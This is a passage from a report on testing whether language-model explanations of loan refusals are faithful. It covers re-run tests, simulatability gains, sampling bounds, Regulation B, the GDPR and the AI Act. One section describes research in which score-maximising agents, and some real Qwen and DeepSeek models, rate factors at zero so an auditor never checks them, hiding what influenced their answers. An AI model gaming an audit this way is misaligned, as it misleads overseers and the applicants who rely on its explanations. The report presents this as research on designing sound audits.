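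On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. With so few questions, the margins of error are wide, and GPT-3.5's score of 0.75 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.

The individual mismatches are more useful than the scores. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on a question about which of two volunteers, a rich man and a low-income man, is incompetent. It got that score even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which substantially affected its answers. A bank that reported only an average could hide this kind of omission.

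Most of this method also works on a separate decider, and parts of it become simpler. Matton and colleagues needed 50 responses to each version of a question because the models' answers varied, and the second language model sometimes made mistakes when it rewrote the questions. A loan application has named fields that ordinary code can change, and a deterministic decider needs only one run for each version. The method still has difficulty with related concepts, because income and loan size are as hard to separate in a table as in a story.

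### Which facts to test

Rerunning the decider for every fact in every letter may be impractical. Testing only the facts described as important in each letter would require fewer runs, but *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can reward a model for hiding what influenced it.

In their setting, a model answers a question and rates the influence of each factor from 0 to 1. The auditor replaces a factor several times and measures how often the answer changes. The model loses points according to the square of the difference between its rating and the measured share. For a factor with true influence Δ and n replacements, even a perfectly honest rating loses on average:

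Δ(1 − Δ) / n

If a factor changes the answer half the time and the auditor tries three replacements, an honest rating still has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.083, because three trials can't show a share of exactly one half. If the auditor checks factors in proportion to their ratings, a factor rated zero is never checked and adds no loss, so the model gets a lower expected loss by rating the factor zero than by rating it honestly.

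Zhang and colleagues calculated the best strategy for a simulated agent designed only to maximize its score, and found that it would rate 37 percent of factors at zero to avoid checks. When the auditor reserved 10 percent of its checks for factors chosen regardless of the ratings, about 98 percent of the ratings were truthful. Giving the agent a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checked led it to report influence for factors that had none.

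Five real language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families followed the same incentives when the prompt listed the expected reward for each option. They followed them much less when they had to work out the rewards themselves. A loan narrator usually gets no score, so it has little incentive to hide anything. But developers could unintentionally create that incentive if they use audit results to choose between prompts or train narrators.

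Random checks are useful even without such pressure, because a tester who checks only the named facts can never find an omission. Suppose each letter names the same three of 17 features, and the bank makes one extra run per letter to test one of the other 14, chosen at random. Over 1,000 letters, it will test each omitted feature about 71 times. One run can't show that a particular letter leaves out nothing important, but the runs together are enough to show that the letters regularly do.

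### Predicting the next decision from the text

A good explanation should also help its reader anticipate the decider. To test this, researchers show someone a decision and ask what the decider would do with a related case, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

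If readers predict 70 percent of decisions correctly without an explanation and 80 percent with one, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33 percent.

Mayne and colleagues applied this to 18 language models that explained their own answers, using 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as the readers. The gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. Some errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. Even a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have gained only 78 percent. The actual gain for that model was 36 percent.

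Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, from 30–36 percent to 28–33 percent. They take the difference as evidence that models have some self-knowledge. But the replacements were nearly as useful even though, much like justifications written without the record, they came from models with no access to how the first model had reached its answer. A high gain therefore doesn't prove that a separate narrator used the record.

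Language models may share many assumptions about what matters in a medical or business case, which would explain why one can describe another so well. A random forest might not share them. The German model treated a "critical" credit history as a point in the applicant's favour, so a reader relying on common sense would wrongly predict its decisions in those cases. These cases best test whether a letter conveys anything about the decider.

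Language models also make doubtful substitutes for human readers. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, using test cases of which the classifier had got half wrong. A reader who always gave the correct label would score 50 percent. With no explanation and no examples, the language models scored above 70 percent on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations changed their predictions very little. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may make better use of explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend using several models as readers, including many of the decider's errors, and choosing tasks that the readers can't easily solve.

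Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that both people and language models predicted a model's answers better after reading its explanations. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers wrote the follow-up questions and on the reader. A weaker language model improved by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one by 15, partly because the stronger one predicted more answers correctly without help.

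A second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared two ways of presenting the same kind of evidence about how models answered questions on a passage. A fixed template that quoted the most influential sentence improved GPT-5 mini's predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the evidence as smoother prose, the predictions improved by only about two points. The reader was again a language model, so this doesn't show which format would suit a loan applicant, but it is a reason to test a plain template before using a language model to write the explanations.

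Direct evidence about a separate decider is scarce. In one such test, in *Quality Without Usefulness*, narratives did not significantly improve language models' predictions of how a forecast would move. Even with narratives, the models were only about 11 percentage points more accurate than a reader who always answered "higher".

### Testing the tests

A test of faithfulness can be unreliable, and this is hard to detect without cases where the true reason is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates such cases by altering facts stored in language models. One version of a model is altered to represent Rihanna as a researcher, and another to represent her as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked if she is a singer, but for different reasons. A good test should rate "she is a researcher" as the better explanation for the first version and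 "she is a lawyer" as the better one for the second.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven published measures on four tasks with two models. No measure consistently beat random choice, which would be right half the time. The most reliable measure, which rewords a model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, did significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons.

The measures may be better than the experiment makes them look, for two reasons. A tie counted as a failure, so measures that give only a yes or no scored close to zero, while graded versions of the same measures did much better. The alterations also did not always work. On one task, the altered model gave the supposedly faithful explanation the lower probability more than half the time.

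The measures mostly concern models that reason in words, but the idea behind the experiment transfers well to other deciders. A bank could build two simple deciders, one that refuses people for high debt and one that refuses them for missed payments, and give each an applicant with both problems. Both would refuse the applicant, but for different reasons, and nobody would have to alter a language model's beliefs. A sound test should accept the letter about debt for the first decider and reject it for the second, and the re-run test would do so. If the bank then combined the two rules in one decider, the re-run test would wrongly reject both the letter about debt and one about missed payments, and the bank would have found this weakness before relying on the test.

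### What a claim of verification should state

The claim "Our explanations are verified" is too vague to be useful, because it could mean that a program compared three numbers with a table or that auditors reran the decider on thousands of changed applications. The accompanying table gives an invented example of a more specific claim, for a bank that sent 10,000 letters in October.

| What to state | Example |
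|---|---|
| Kinds of statement covered | Values, directions and ranks of the three main factors, but not suggested causes, advice or tone |
| Evidence used | SHAP values saved with each decision, and ten re-runs of the decider per letter, two of them on randomly chosen facts |
| Independence of the checker | Claims extracted by a model from a different company than the narrator's, with results reviewed by staff who did not build the system |
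| Software versions | Decider, narrator, extractor, prompts, and the reference data for the SHAP values |
| Miss rate | The checker missed 6 of 50 letters known to contain errors |
| Sample | 300 letters chosen at random, with no errors found |

The first row prevents the most likely misunderstanding, which is that "verified" covers the whole letter. The miss rate is the figure organisations are most likely to leave out, because they can measure it only by collecting letters they already know to be wrong.

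### What 300 clean letters show

Finding no errors in 300 letters does not mean that there are none in the other 9,700. If a share p of all letters is false, and the checker never misses an error, the chance of drawing 300 correct letters at random is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

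The 95 percent upper bound is therefore about 1 percent, or roughly 100 false letters in 10,000. The true number could be zero, but if the rate were higher than 1 percent, a sample of this size would have contained at least one error more than 95 percent of the time. When no errors are found, the bound is approximately three divided by the number of letters checked, so a bank would need about 3,000 letters without an error to lower it to 0.1 percent.

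A checker that misses errors raises the bound. If it catches a share s of the false letters, the bound becomes approximately:

p ≈ 0.0099 / s

The checker in the table caught 44 of the 50 planted errors in the test set, or 88 percent, which raises the bound to about 113 letters in 10,000. A checker that caught only half would raise it to about 200. These figures also hold only if the errors in the letters are as easy to catch as the planted ones, but planted errors are often easier.

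The bound applies to the letters as a whole and can be much weaker for particular groups. If 30 of the 300 letters went to applicants under 25, finding no errors among them is compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5 percent for that group. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that some narrators made far more mistakes for some groups than for others, so a bank should draw a large enough sample from each group it cares about. It also needs to start a new sample when it changes the decider, the narrator or the prompt, because the old letters came from a different system.

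## Legal duties to give the real reasons

When a letter written by a language model is the official explanation of a decision, the law may require it to be true. Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and people in the European Union have a right to an explanation of many automated decisions. Both sets of laws concern the decision itself, not the record of it, so a letter that matches a misleading record can still break them.

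### What US lenders must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains its detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation and an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either give its specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The lender can't just cite its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach the minimum score.

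The commentary requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, the letter may cite only factors that the system scored, and it must include all the principal ones. This applies even when the applicant may not see how a factor relates to the decision. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. A narrator therefore breaks the rule if it replaces a surprising reason with a more sensible one.

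A language model that faithfully copies the record it is given can still state a false reason. If the SHAP values in that record assign weight to a basic bank account that the scoring model never uses, a letter citing the account will match the record but name a factor that played no part in the score.

In the two-rule refusal, the letter citing the debt ratio would probably comply, although it omitted the missed payments. When a single factor triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor, and this letter did. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to disclose factors the engine never checked.

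Some decisions combine a score with a person's judgment. If the score is inconclusive and an employee then refuses the application, the stated reasons must come from both the score and the employee's judgment. A language model that received only SHAP values could not write the refusal letter correctly.

### Choosing the principal reasons

The commentary allows more than one method of picking the main reasons from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons, as in this invented example.

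| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 10 | 18 | 30 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 34 | 32 |

Debt is the main reason under the first method, at 14 points below the average compared with 8 for time in the job. Time in the job is the main reason under the second, at 20 points below compared with 12 for debt. Either answer would comply with Regulation B.

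In a scorecard that simply adds up points, SHAP values calculated with random applicants as the baseline equal the gaps in the second method, here −20 and −12. A random forest doesn't give separate points for each factor, so a lender using one can't calculate these gaps. The commentary also allows other methods with "substantially similar" results, but the lender would have to argue that its SHAP values meet this standard without having the gaps to compare them with.

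The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A short list of factors can therefore satisfy the law. Most of what a narrator adds, such as comparisons, suggested causes and advice, is optional, and each addition could mislead. A cautious bank could use a template for the official reasons, let the narrator write only the accompanying explanation, and check that the two agree.

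### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 changes

The CFPB applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 took the position that lenders may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form when it was not the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

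The CFPB described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the guidance, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The National Consumer Law Center's guidance for lawyers (NCLC, 2025) explains how they can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. The underlying duty did not depend on the circulars, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still contained the accuracy requirement in August 2026.

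By then the bureau had made other changes to the regulation, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued in April 2026 removed liability for practices that harm a protected group without any intent to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed against it in October.

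The first change could still affect letters written by language models, which can make more mistakes for some groups than for others, as Van den Bulck and colleagues found. Under the new rule, a lender whose letters misled more women than men would not be liable for the difference itself, but each false statement of reasons could still violate the regulation. A second rule, issued in May, dropped reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, which will make those reasons harder for outsiders to study.

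States can add their own requirements. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). Seeing the data would help an applicant find errors but would not show her which entries had counted against her.

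### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 allows them in some circumstances, such as when a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

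The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruled on what that information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the scoring company said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information was false, and asked whether the right to information would mean anything if companies could give false answers.

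The Court of Justice decided that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding what led to it. A justification written without a record of how the decision was made could meet this standard only by luck.

The right is less certain when a person takes part in the decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling, from 2023, in which the Court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A bank whose clerks review every file could argue that its decisions are not solely automated. But people in the loan experiment by He and colleagues accepted most of the model's wrong predictions, so a court would have good reason to ask how often the clerks overrule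 the decider.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could help with decisions that involve a clerk. It covers decisions an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a lender with a traditional rule engine might fall outside Article 86 even if a language model wrote its letters.

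Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since even training does not reliably prevent the bias.

The EU postponed many of these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended timetable keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date but delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). The new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027 (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). These uses include credit assessment (National Law Review).

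The delay covers Article 14 but not Article 86. However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is also delayed. A bank could therefore argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 identifies the systems by referring to the list in Annex III, and that legislators would have postponed the article itself if they had wanted it delayed. Until a court settles the question, the applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR where it applies.

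| Duty | What the explanation must describe | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, § 1002.9 | The factors the lender actually considered or scored | In force |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The procedure and principles actually applied | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not postponed by name, but its effect on credit decisions is uncertain |
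| AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing, since it concerns oversight | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment |

### One false letter

Suppose a woman asks for a 24-month loan and an employee enters 48 months by mistake. The lender's model automatically refuses her, mainly because of the loan's length. Her "critical" credit history lowered the estimated risk, as it did for applicants in the German data. The language model explaining the refusal gives her credit history as the main reason and omits the loan's length.

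This letter violates Regulation B in two ways. It cites a factor that was not a reason for the refusal, and it leaves out one that was. It would also fail to meet the EU requirement to explain the procedure the lender actually applied.

The applicant loses her best chance of finding the typing error, which she would have noticed at once if the letter had mentioned 48 months. She may spend weeks disputing her credit history. If she gets the "critical" label removed, the model may rate her as a worse risk. If she asks for a human review, she will probably argue about her credit history, and the reviewer may confirm the label and uphold the refusal. She still has the right under the GDPR to correct her data, but she doesn't know which entry to correct.

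In the United States, the lender is responsible. The CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities* makes it liable for the applicant's actual losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case. In a class action, punitive damages are limited to $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. Buying the narrator from another company probably would not change this. Regulation B protects a lender when a third party sends a faulty notice, if the lender supplied accurate information on time and had reasonable procedures to prevent violations, but this protection is part of a rule on applications made to several lenders on someone's behalf.

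The lender could also argue that the mistake was an inadvertent error, a category that includes a "computer malfunction". It would have to show that the error was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to avoid it. A court might doubt that a language model had malfunctioned when it ran normally and wrote a false sentence. The argument would be especially weak if the lender sent the letters unchecked despite knowing that its narrator often reversed factors. Records of the lender's checks, including how many errors those checks miss, would strengthen its case.

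A lender that discovers an inadvertent error in a letter must correct it as soon as possible. This duty alone gives the lender little reason to look for errors, but having to show that its procedures are reasonable does give it a reason to look.

The GDPR places responsibility on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In CK's case, the scoring company had to provide the explanation, although the phone operator had refused the contract. A lender that runs its own decider and narrator would be the controller for both, and the applicant could take it to court and claim compensation for any damage.

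To prove what went wrong, she or a regulator would need several records:

- her original application and the data the decider received, which would reveal the typing error
- the SHAP values and the letter, which would reveal the reversed factor and the omission
- the version of the decider that refused her, which could show whether a 24-month loan would have passed

Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications, the information they used to evaluate them, and the refusal notices for 25 months. It doesn't clearly cover SHAP values calculated after the decision, or old versions of a model. The applicant has five years to sue, so a lender that deletes its records as soon as the rule allows may have none left when the applicant sues. The AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, but those provisions have also been postponed.

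### Trade secrets and unreadable explanations

Companies have some good reasons to withhold details. A scoring formula can be expensive to develop, and applicants who knew every threshold could adjust their answers without becoming more likely to repay. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK anything more.

The Vienna court's expert wanted the company to disclose much more. It would have given CK her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It would also have given her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check whether the company's account was accurate. A specialist could have used this material to expose a false explanation, but most customers could not have, and the list might have revealed other people's data.

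The Court of Justice accepted neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step as an adequate explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company that believes the information includes a trade secret may not decide for itself to withhold it, but must inform an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

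This arrangement gives the applicant a readable text and lets someone else examine the evidence behind it, but few people will go to court over a letter that sounds reasonable. CK, whose dispute was over a €10 phone contract, got her ruling more than five years after an Austrian court first decided in her favour.

The judgment also suggests an explanation that avoids much of this conflict. A company could tell the applicant how far different data would have changed the result, for example that it would have approved the loan for 24 months. This reveals little about the formula, and the applicant can understand it without training. A regulator with access to the decider could check it with a re-run test.
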